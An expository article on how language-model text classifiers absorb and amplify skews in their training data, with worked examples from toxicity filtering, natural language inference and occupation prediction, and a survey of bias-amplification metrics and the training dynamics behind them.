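# How language models amplify dataset bias in text classification, and how it is reduced in the data or during training

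## Text classifiers and the skews in their training data

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as toxic or not toxic. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, and recruiting software uses them to sort people by occupation. To build one, developers collect texts, have people label them, and train the model until its labels mostly match the human ones. The model is now usually a language model, a neural network already trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Labelled datasets tend to contain patterns that are irrelevant to the task, and ordinary training has no built-in way to distinguish these from the relevant ones. A classifier that learns the irrelevant patterns takes on the bias of its dataset. Sometimes its predictions are more skewed than the data, which researchers call bias amplification.

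Toxicity filters are the best-known example. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) described filters that gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The filters were trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives a very rough estimate that 58% of comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). On this dataset, a filter that based its decision only on the presence of "gay" would therefore be right more often if it labelled those comments toxic. The word "muslim" was skewed in the same direction but less strongly, appearing in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of comments overall.

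### From a text to a label

A language model can serve as a classifier in three ways. One is to fine-tune an encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder reads the whole text at once and turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. BERT's pretraining, as *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes it, consisted of guessing tokens that the procedure had hidden, 15% of the total, and of judging whether one sentence followed another. For classification, developers add a small output layer, the classification head, and continue training on labelled examples of the task. The head reads a single vector $h$, which belongs to a marker token at the start of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the computation as

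$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b),$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ a label, and $W$ and $b$ are weights that the head learns.

Developers can also fine-tune a generative model, which predicts the next token, such as those in the GPT and Llama families. They either put a similar head on the vector of the last token or train the model to write the label as a word after the text. The remaining option is to prompt the model without changing its weights. The developer writes an instruction ("Is this comment toxic? Answer yes or no"), adds a few labelled examples or none, and reads the label off the answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models*, associate fine-tuning mostly with models of under a billion parameters and prompting with much larger ones, which are expensive to train further, though they note that size doesn't determine the method.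 A prompted classifier has no training set for the task, so its skews must come from pretraining, any later general tuning, or the prompt.

In each case the model gives every label a score, the logit, which can be any real number. (Some commercial services return only the text of the answer and keep the scores hidden.) The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ labels into probabilities that add up to one:

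$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a toxic logit 1.5 below its non-toxic logit. It then assigns the sentence a probability of about 18% of being toxic. If adding only the word "gay" to the sentence raises the toxic logit by 2, that probability rises to about 62%.

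The last step is to apply a decision rule. The classifier can return the label with the highest probability, or it can call a comment toxic only above some threshold. The example sentence counts as toxic at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. Dixon and colleagues point out that many users of such models skip this step and use the scores directly to sort comments for review, so a skewed score can matter even where no label changes.

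### What ordinary training optimizes

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $N$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for text $x_i$, $y_i$ is the text's label in the dataset, and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for disagreement between the output and the label. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y_i$.

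Two features of this formula cause most of the trouble. It is an average, so every example has the same weight and a rare kind of text can go badly wrong at little cost. A filter that called everything non-toxic would be right on 90.4% of the Wikipedia test comments. The formula also contains nothing about reasons. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, observed that when a crude rule already yields the right output on most examples, the loss gives a model little incentive to learn the rule that people had in mind. Dixon and colleagues explain the "gay" case in the same way. Their network was able to take context into account, but the data held too few harmless uses of the word to produce an error signal that would have forced it to. (How the balance between common and rare groups shifts in the course of training is a separate matter.)

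### Four kinds of skew

The simplest skew is label imbalance, where some labels are much more common than others. Toxic comments are a minority in the Wikipedia data, and a well-known collection of biographies has 118,400 entries for professor, the most common occupation, but only 1,406 for rapper. An uncertain classifier is more likely to be right if it predicts the common label, so its errors are concentrated among examples with the rare label.

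A dataset can also contain too few examples of a group, whatever their labels. The word "bisexual" appeared in 0.03% of the Wikipedia comments, or around forty, and if anything in a smaller share of the toxic ones, so a filter would not learn from these frequencies to associate the word with toxicity. But forty comments are too few to learn reliably how people use the word, and the filter's treatment of the next comment containing it depends heavily on which comments happened to be in the sample.

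Spurious correlations are links between a feature and a label that hold in the dataset but are not what the task is about. "Gay" and toxicity is one. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define the statistical part: an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ form such a pair if

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

in the training data. On its own the formula would also pick out ordinary insults, which do make a comment toxic, so someone still has to judge which correlations belong to the task.

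Research on natural language inference showed that correlations of this kind can arise without any prejudice. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral label). For the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with around 35% for always guessing the most common label, even though a hypothesis without its premise should reveal almost nothing about the label.

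The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a contradiction quickly, people negate something, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. To write an entailment, they make the premise more general, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". The SNLI instructions may have contributed, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the words most typical of that label. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong models of the time on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had misclassified. The best model's accuracy was 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set but 72.7% on these examples. They stress that the artifacts don't make any individual example wrong and that the problem is the distribution of examples. Balancing the labels does not prevent this problem, since the three labels in these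 datasets are about equally common by design.

Biased labels, by contrast, are errors in individual examples that arise when annotators systematically mislabel one kind of text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used an automatic word-based model to estimate the probability that a tweet was in the dialect African American English (AAE). In one widely used dataset of about 25,000 tweets, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on those labels wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in AAE, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

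The correlation alone does not prove that the labels are wrong, since AAE tweets in the sample might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues found better evidence in an experiment where new annotators rated 1,351 tweets. When the instructions mentioned a tweet's likely dialect, the average rating of AAE tweets for "could offend anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as white, so the size of the effect may differ with other annotators.

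Biased labels are also the hardest skew to notice, because the test set usually comes from the same annotators. Sap and colleagues' classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). These figures are consistent with the 46.3% only if at least about seven in eight AAE test tweets were labelled "offensive". Accuracy measured only agreement with the annotators, which was easy to achieve when most of the tweets had the same label.

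One dataset can have all four skews at once, and their causes overlap. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three causes for toxicity data: who is online, who does the labelling, and how developers select comments to label.

A classifier does not necessarily learn every skew in its training data. When it does rely on a spurious correlation, it is using a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the word "never" is associated with the contradiction label, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but Ravuru and Srivastava argue that this association is not enough to show whether a given classifier uses the word. To test that, they had a language model remove the suspect feature from a text while keeping its meaning, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features they checked. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that they had trained on the same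 data, relied on six and was unaffected by features of the contradiction label that BERT used.

### Datasets that recur

Most research on these problems uses a small number of public datasets.

CivilComments is a collection of comments on online news articles. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on data that differs from their training data, has 450,000 comments, each rated for toxicity by at least ten crowd workers. The annotations also record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). Combining each identity with each label (toxic or non-toxic) gives 16 overlapping groups. In the test data, 23% of comments that mention Muslims are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. A small version of BERT, trained with ERM, classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average and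 56.0% in its worst group. Part of that gap may instead come from annotators disagreeing more about comments in some groups than in others.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English. McCoy and colleagues generated a test set called HANS from templates to detect one family of shortcuts, in which a model predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", even though every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI but far below chance on the HANS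 examples where the rule fails. It got none right when the sentences differed only in that the subject and object were swapped.

The Bias in Bios dataset, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built from web pages, has 397,340 short biographies in 28 occupations. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence. The usual measure of bias is the true positive rate (TPR) gap, the difference between women and men in the share whose occupation the classifier recognizes. One simple model recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones.

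### Social bias and shortcut learning

CivilComments and Bias in Bios come from research on social bias, while MNLI and HANS come from research on shortcuts. Li and colleagues define social bias in a language model as the assumption that a person has some characteristic because of their group. Shortcut learning is a broader term that also covers errors that are unfair to no one, such as misreading the sentence about the doctor and the actor.

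Researchers who study shortcuts test whether a model still gets the right answer on data where the shortcut fails, while those who study social bias examine how errors fall on different groups. Whether a disparity is unfair also depends on how the model is used. Dixon and colleagues imagine a filter that scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about gay life are put at a disadvantage. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish them as they go, those comments appear sooner than others.

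Statistically, though, the two problems have the same form. An attribute (an identity term, or complete word overlap) goes with a label in most training examples. The exceptions are a minority, made up of harmless comments that mention gay people in one case and overlapping pairs without entailment in the other. ERM does badly on the minority in both cases, and giving those examples more influence can help. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same procedure for both problems, retraining the last layer of each classifier on a sample in which all such groups were equally large. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points. On CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group reached 70.1%, as good as the same technique achieves with human annotations of identity.

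The parallel is limited because grammar determines the correct answers in HANS, while people disagree about whether a tweet is offensive. A method that treats the labels as correct will reproduce any errors the annotators made.

### Where to intervene

Developers can act on a skew before training, during training, or on the outputs. Before training they change the dataset, which goes by the name of data curation. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed non-toxic, that contained the over-represented identity terms. During training the source data stay as they are and the procedure changes, for instance by giving a harmless comment that mentions gay people ten times the weight of an ordinary one in the average loss. On the outputs, a correction can subtract something from the toxic logit or move the threshold. (Some methods build such a correction into the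 training loss, so the boundary between the last two is blurred.)

A company's options for reducing bias depend on what it can access. If it rents a language model over the internet, it can usually edit the prompt and correct the outputs, but it cannot reweight the training examples because it doesn't have them.

The choice of remedy also depends on the kind of skew. Changing the decision threshold is an easy way to correct for label imbalance, but it works poorly against a spurious correlation. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% so that "I am a gay man" is no longer flagged also lets through every abusive comment that scores between 50% and 80%. When the labels are biased, giving the same examples more weight only repeats the annotators' mistakes. The direct remedy is to relabel the texts, with instructions such as those that Sap and colleagues tried.

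## How bias amplification is measured

A classifier amplifies bias when its predictions differ more between groups than the labels in its dataset do. Suppose that 20% of the comments that mention a religion in a dataset are toxic, compared with 10% of the other comments. A classifier that labels 20% and 10% of them toxic reproduces this gap of 10 percentage points without amplifying it. One that labels 24% and 8% toxic amplifies the gap to 16 points. Removing the amplification only brings a classifier back to the level of bias in its data.

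Researchers have turned this comparison into several metrics, which differ in how they define a skew and what they compare it with. For the same model, one metric can show that a bias is amplified while another shows that it isn't.

### Counting what occurs together

The first metric came from image labelling. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained models to name the activity in a photograph and the person performing it. They defined the bias score of an activity $o$ towards a gender $g$ as

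$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')},$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that combine the two. Women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking images in the training data and in 84% of those in the model's predictions, so the amplification for cooking is 17 points.

Zhao and colleagues averaged this difference over all activities to get one figure for the whole model. For each activity, they used the gender that had more than half of the training images. The mean was 0.050, or 5 points, although only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. For activities in which one gender had over 70% of the images, the mean was 0.072. The metric can be computed from predictions on unlabeled test images, as long as they resemble the training images.

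The cut-off at one half can make the score misleading when a dataset contains many more people of one gender. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows this with a small example of 90 men, 30 of whom are painting, and 30 women, 20 of whom are painting. Women are twice as likely to be painting, but 60% of the painters are men, so painting counts as a male activity. If a model labels every woman as painting and no man, it makes the association between women and painting as strong as possible. Yet the men's share of the painters falls from 60% to zero, giving a score of −0.6, which indicates a large reduction in bias.

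This also happened with real data. The photo collection COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. One model associated ovens with women more strongly than the data did, and its score for ovens was −0.10.

Wang and Russakovsky's own metric compares each group's predictions with that group's rate in the data:

$$\mathrm{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{n_A n_T}\sum_{a,t} s_{at}\,\big[P(\hat T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)\big].$$

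Here $A_a = 1$ means that a person belongs to group $a$. The true value of label $t$ is $T_t$ and the predicted value is $\hat T_t$, and there are $n_A$ groups and $n_T$ labels. The sign $s_{at}$ is $+1$ if the group and the label occur together in the data more often than expected by chance, and $-1$ otherwise. In the painting example, the women's rate rises from 2/3 to 1 and the men's falls from 1/3 to 0. Both changes strengthen the association, and the score is +0.33.

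The arrow in the name stands for the direction of influence. When a model predicts both gender and objects, the person's gender can influence the predicted object, or the object can influence the predicted gender, and the older metric mixes the two. In COCO, men made up 70% of the people in images with keyboards, but 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men but predicted "man" too often in images with keyboards, so the amplification came from the gender predictions. A text classifier usually predicts only the task label, so only the direction from group to label applies.

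Scores of this kind can depend heavily on the decision threshold and the random seed. The same COCO model had a mean amplification of 0.040 by the older metric and labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the decision threshold until the predicted share matched the data, and the amplification fell to 0.001. The remedy that Zhao and colleagues had proposed, constraints on the predictions for the whole test set, reduced it to 0.021. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can have similar accuracy and quite different fairness scores, yet 25 of the 48 fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky surveyed gave no error bars.

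### Amplification as a difference in errors

For two groups and one yes-or-no label, the directional metric has a simpler form, which subtracts the gap between the groups in the data from the gap in the predictions. If the data contain a gap, the result is twice the directional score. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this form in *BRIDGE the Gap* to study software that scores students' written answers.

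This form shows which errors produce amplification. Let $p(g)$ be the share of group $g$ that has the label in the data and $\hat p(g)$ the share that the classifier gives it to. Let $\mathrm{FP}_g$ be the share of the group that gets the label wrongly, and $\mathrm{FN}_g$ the share that should have it but doesn't get it. Both are shares of the whole group, unlike the usual false positive rate, which is a share of the true negatives only. Every false positive adds to the predicted share and every false negative subtracts from it, so

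$$\hat p(g) - p(g) = \mathrm{FP}_g - \mathrm{FN}_g.$$

Now let $a$ be the group with the higher rate in the data and $b$ the other. Amplification is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Amp} &= [\hat p(a) - \hat p(b)] - [p(a) - p(b)] \\
&= [\hat p(a) - p(a)] - [\hat p(b) - p(b)] \\
&= (\mathrm{FP}_a - \mathrm{FP}_b) + (\mathrm{FN}_b - \mathrm{FN}_a).
\end{aligned}$$

It is the gap in false positives plus the opposite gap in false negatives. The toxicity filter from the start of this section could have made the following errors, all of them invented, on 1,000 comments of each kind:

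| | Comments that mention a religion | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic in the data | 200 | 100 |
| False positives | 60 | 10 |
| False negatives | 20 | 30 |
| Toxic in the predictions | 240 | 80 |

The false positives account for 5 of the 6 points by which the gap grew (6% − 1%), and the false negatives account for the other point (3% − 2%). This filter's developers should therefore look first at harmless comments about religion.

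If a classifier makes no errors, all four terms are zero and so is the amplification. This is exact only when the data gap is computed from the same examples that the classifier labels. If the training set is the baseline, chance differences between training and test data also affect the measured amplification. Wang and Russakovsky count the zero for an error-free classifier as an advantage, because avoiding amplification never conflicts with accuracy. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive a label equally often, which conflicts with accuracy whenever the true rates differ.

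An amplification score of zero doesn't show that a classifier is fair. If the filter wrongly flagged 60 comments about religion and missed 60 toxic ones, the errors would cancel out in the score, but the 60 harmless comments would still be flagged. Wang and Russakovsky found a real case in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its amplification by race was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the false positive rates of the two racial groups they compared differed widely at all realistic thresholds. A classifier would also score zero if it perfectly reproduced biased labels, such as the skewed "offensive" labels on tweets in African American English.

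A negative score can also occur when the classifier reverses the bias and makes it larger. For example, if the data gap is +10 points and the predicted gap is −30, the score is −40.

### How a TPR gap compounds an imbalance

The TPR gap reflects only false negatives, the members of a class that the classifier misses. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that such a gap is enough to worsen an existing gender imbalance if the classifier misses the underrepresented gender at a higher rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of people in occupation $y$ who have gender $g$, and let $g'$ be the other gender. If $\pi < 0.5$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_g < \mathrm{TPR}_{g'}$, then the share of $g$ among the people whom the classifier correctly assigns to $y$ is smaller than $\pi$.

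The proof takes one application of Bayes' rule. With $G$ for a person's gender, $Y$ for the true occupation and $\hat Y$ for the predicted one,

$$P(G = g \mid \hat Y = Y = y) = \pi \cdot \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_g}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g'}}.$$

The denominator is a weighted average of the two TPRs, so it is larger than the lower of them, $\mathrm{TPR}_g$. The fraction is therefore below one, and the product is below $\pi$. The inequality holds without the condition $\pi < 0.5$, which only ensures that the gender whose share falls was already the minority.

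In the Bias in Bios test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women, so a group of 1,000 surgeons would include 146 women and 854 men. The simple classifier that recognizes 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men would find about 80 women and 606 men, making women 11.6% of the surgeons it recognizes.

Across the 28 occupations, the TPR gap in favour of women correlated with the share of women in the occupation, with a coefficient between 0.82 and 0.86 depending on the type of classifier. The effect accumulates if one classifier's correct predictions become the next one's candidates. With the surgeons' TPRs held fixed, the share of women would fall to about 4.4% after five rounds. The imbalances also grew when De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated a gap that changed along with the share of women.

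The theorem covers only correct predictions. A recruiter who searches for surgeons sees everyone the classifier labels as a surgeon, including people who are not surgeons, so enough false positives among women could raise women's share of the list above 14.6%.

The TPR gap is still commonly used. It is the main fairness metric in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), where a language model chooses between two occupations for each biography by picking the one with the higher logit. One advantage of the TPR gap is that it hardly depends on the make-up of the test set. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios and tested it on the original test data and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women in the training data was 0.78 on the original test data and 0.75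 on the balanced data.

The correlation for the gap in precision, the share of people labelled as nurses who really are nurses, changed from 0.71 on the original test data to −0.80 or −0.89 on the balanced versions, depending on how Orgad and Belinkov balanced them. A likely reason is that over 90% of the nurses in the dataset are women. With so many real nurses among the women, even a large number of false positives lowers the precision for women only slightly. When the numbers of male and female nurses are equal, false positives lower it more.

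### Comparing one joint model with separate models

A group may also have higher error rates because its texts are harder to classify. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, therefore took as their baseline the errors that remain when each group has a model of its own. Let $R_s(f)$ be the expected test error of model $f$ on group $s$, let $\hat f$ be a joint model trained on both groups, and let $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ be models trained on one group each. Their measure is the ratio

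$$\mathrm{ADD} = \frac{|R_2(\hat f) - R_1(\hat f)|}{|R_2(\hat f_2) - R_1(\hat f_1)|},$$

short for "amplification of difficulty disparity". If separate models have error rates of 10% and 14%, and the joint model has 8% and 16%, the disparity has doubled and the ratio is 2. Anything above 1 counts as amplification.

The ratio doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, so it can contradict the metrics that compare label rates. Suppose a joint filter wrongly flags 5% of the comments about religion and misses none that it should flag. In the other comments, it misses 5% and wrongly flags none. The error rate is 5% in both groups, so the ratio is zero (as long as the separate models differ). But by the formula for false positives and false negatives, the filter has widened the gap by 10 percentage points.

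The metrics can also disagree in the opposite direction. Subramonian and colleagues analyzed a form of linear regression that serves as a simplified neural network. Their theory predicts ratios above 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlation. A metric based on how much a model enlarges an existing correlation would miss this amplification.

In another of their experiments, the joint model reduced the disparity. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red training images and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. The joint network had similar error rates on both colours, because it could learn the shapes from the more accurately labelled red images. The ratio is hard to interpret when the separate models are almost equally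 good, because the denominator is then close to zero and even a small disparity in the joint model produces a large ratio.

### Comparing a language model with its corpus

A pretrained language model has no labelled dataset to serve as a baseline, but researchers can compare it with the text of its pretraining corpus. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) did this for a version of BERT further pretrained on hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "black female" or "white male", and hid one word in each. Soetan then measured the probability the model gave to words like "refused" or "agitated" in the gap, compared with the same sentence about a white man, and checked whether each word was more or less frequent in notes about patients of that race than in notes about white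 patients.

Soetan reports that 21 of 32 statistically significant findings (65.6%) contradicted the corpus, and concludes that the model mostly amplifies bias rather than inheriting it. But a finding counts as a contradiction only if the differences in the model and the corpus have opposite signs. For example, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about white patients, but the model reversed this difference, giving the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men. If the model had doubled the difference in the corpus, which is amplification in the usual sense, the finding would have counted as a "reflection" of the data. The 65.6% is therefore not evidence that the model enlarged differences in the corpus.

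The number of findings is also doubtful. Elsewhere the audit lists 17 significant findings, but its comparison with the corpus includes words not on that list, such as "cooperative". One of the 17 compares white women with white men, and there are no separate corpus figures for these groups. Of the other 16, 13 have opposite signs according to the published rates, so reversals would be more common in a consistent count.

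Some of these signs mean little because the corpus sample looks very small. All the rates for Hispanic patients are multiples of about 4.17 per 10,000, which suggests around 2,400 tokens of notes and a single occurrence of "agitated". The rate of "agitated" was 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for white patients. Judging by the other rates, one fewer occurrence in Black patients' notes would have reversed the sign.

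Even a sound audit of this type would describe only the model's associations, and a classifier built on the model might behave differently. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) found very low correlations between bias scores based on word probabilities and those based on natural language inference. They recommend using both and also testing the model on its actual task.

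### Opposite verdicts on the same model

Whether a model has widened a gap between groups can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of one group's comments and 5% of another's are toxic in the data, and a filter flags 4% and 1%, the difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. But the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is further from equality, a ratio of 1. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind, the disparate impact ratio, on the data behind the COMPAS debate. That ratio was 0.48 in the data and 0.37 in a logistic regression's predictions, so by this measure the model made the racial disparity worse.

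Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, used the same data to compare the directional metric with one of their own. Theirs relies on a small helper model, the attacker, which guesses a label from a person's group. If $\Psi^D$ is the attacker's success at guessing the true labels and $\Psi^M$ its success at guessing the classifier's predictions, the score is

$$\mathrm{DPA} = \frac{\Psi^M - \Psi^D}{\Psi^M + \Psi^D}.$$

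DPA was designed to also work on balanced data, where the directional metric always gives zero. In a balanced version of the COMPAS data, half of the white and half of the Black defendants had a new arrest within two years. A decision tree trained on this data predicted a new arrest for 34% of the white and 46% of the Black defendants. The directional metric gave 0.000 and DPA gave 0.100. Anyone who balances a dataset and then checks the trained model with the directional metric would miss such a gap.

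On the unbalanced data, the two metrics gave opposite signs. The tree also predicted each defendant's race from age and criminal record, and Tokas and colleagues measured how strongly these predictions were linked to new arrests. In the data, Black defendants made up 53% of the people without a new arrest and 67% of those with one. In the tree's predictions, the shares were 60% and 58%. The link had nearly disappeared, and the directional metric gave −0.078, a reduction in bias, while DPA gave +0.063, an amplification.

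DPA's score is positive because it accounts for the tree's mistakes. The tree guessed race correctly only about 69% of the time, and random mistakes weaken any correlation. To keep these mistakes from making the tree look less biased, Tokas and colleagues randomly flipped 31% of the true race labels before comparing them with the tree's guesses. The guesses were easier to predict than the altered labels, and Tokas and colleagues consider the positive score correct.

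Their published counts, however, suggest that the positive DPA may only mean that the tree answered "Black" more often than "white". Someone who ignored the arrests and always answered "Black" would match 59% of the tree's guesses and about 54% of the flipped labels. With plain accuracy as the attacker's score, that difference is enough to make DPA positive. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics rest on different ideas of bias. If an employer hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women, the data are unbiased by the directional metric because the hiring rates are equal, but biased by DPA because the counts differ. They recommend the directional metric for such data.

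## Why training enlarges a skew

Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so it does not reward the model for exaggerating a skew. One cause of amplification is the final step, where the classifier turns probabilities into decisions. The other causes come from how models learn from a limited number of examples.

### From probabilities to decisions

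Suppose 70% of the texts containing a certain cue have label A, and nothing else in these texts helps to tell the labels apart. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, gives label A a probability of 0.7 for each text, so its probabilities only reproduce the skew in the data. But if the classifier returns the most likely label, it assigns label A to all of these texts, and the share with that label rises from 70% in the data to 100% in the predictions.

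Always answering A gives the highest accuracy, because it is right for 70% of these texts. A classifier that answered at random, choosing A 70% of the time, would preserve the original proportion but be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for an idealized case where the examples of each label follow a normal distribution. They measured how much more often a classifier predicts the more common label than it occurs in the data, across all examples rather than by group. If three quarters of the examples have that label and the means of the two distributions are half a standard deviation apart, their formula implies that the best possible classifier assigns it to about 99% of examples. The effect disappears if both labels are equally common.

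The decision rule doesn't always widen a gap between groups. If 70% of the ambiguous texts with the cue and 30% of those without it have label A, the classifier labels all of the first group A and none of the second, so a gap of 40 percentage points becomes one of 100. But if the shares are 20% and 10%, both are below one half, so the classifier never answers A and the gap vanishes. The gap grows most when the threshold lies between the two groups' probabilities.

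In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020), Jia, Meng and colleagues tested whether the decision rule explains all of the amplification. They used the task on which Zhao and colleagues had first measured it, naming activities in photographs, and measured amplification both by adding up the model's probabilities and by counting its top answers. The mean amplification was 0.032 in the probabilities and 0.097 in the top answers. When they corrected the probabilities to remove almost all the amplification in them, the figure for the top answers fell only to 0.067. Most of the amplification in this case therefore seems to come from forcing the model to choose one answer. The model got only about 23% of the images right, so it was probably uncertain about many of them, and the forced choice could account for a smaller share of the amplification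 in an easier task.

The amplification in the probabilities needs another explanation. Jia and colleagues noticed that the probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. They suspected a connection to the amplification but left the question open. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) later found only a weak relation between overconfidence and amplification.

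### How little a small group counts

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps. The gradient of the loss determines each step, since it gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Because ERM averages the loss over all examples, its gradient is also an average, which Wang and colleagues split by group:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat R = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \hat R_g.$$

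Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, $n$ is the total, and $\hat R_g$ is the average loss within the group. A group with 1% of the examples has a weight of 0.01. In the science tests that Wang and colleagues studied, 3.76% of English learners' answers scored high, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. So the model learned to recognize good answers almost entirely from other students' work.

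Suppose a classifier has two labels and only one feature, a cue that points to the right label in 99% of the training examples and to the wrong one in the other 1%, the exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the cue's weight up or down in proportion to the probability that the model gives the wrong label. At the start this probability is 50% for every example, so the majority's total push is 99 times that of the exceptions.

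As the weight grows, each majority example pulls on it less and each exception pulls on it more. The pulls balance when the model gives the cue's label a probability of 99%, because ninety-nine majority examples, each with 1% on the wrong label, offset one exception with 99% on the wrong label. By then the average loss has dropped from 0.69 to about 0.06, and the model is confidently wrong about every exception.

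Relying on the cue helps a model on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models, that there is a trade-off between the test loss and how strongly the output depends on the spurious feature. A model that ignored the feature could have a higher loss on that test data, so a developer who looks only at in-distribution results has no reason to prefer it.

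### Easy features come first

We can now add a second feature, the real signal for the task, which is right in every example but harder to learn. At the start of training, the average gradient on this feature's weight is 0.5. If the model has already learned the cue, the gradient is only about 0.02 (0.99 × 0.01 from the majority and the same amount from the exceptions). That is about one twenty-fifth of the original gradient, and half of it comes from the 1% of examples in which the cue is wrong. Without any exceptions, the gradient would shrink towards zero as the cue's weight grew.

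This effect is called gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when there are two labels and two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, and the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

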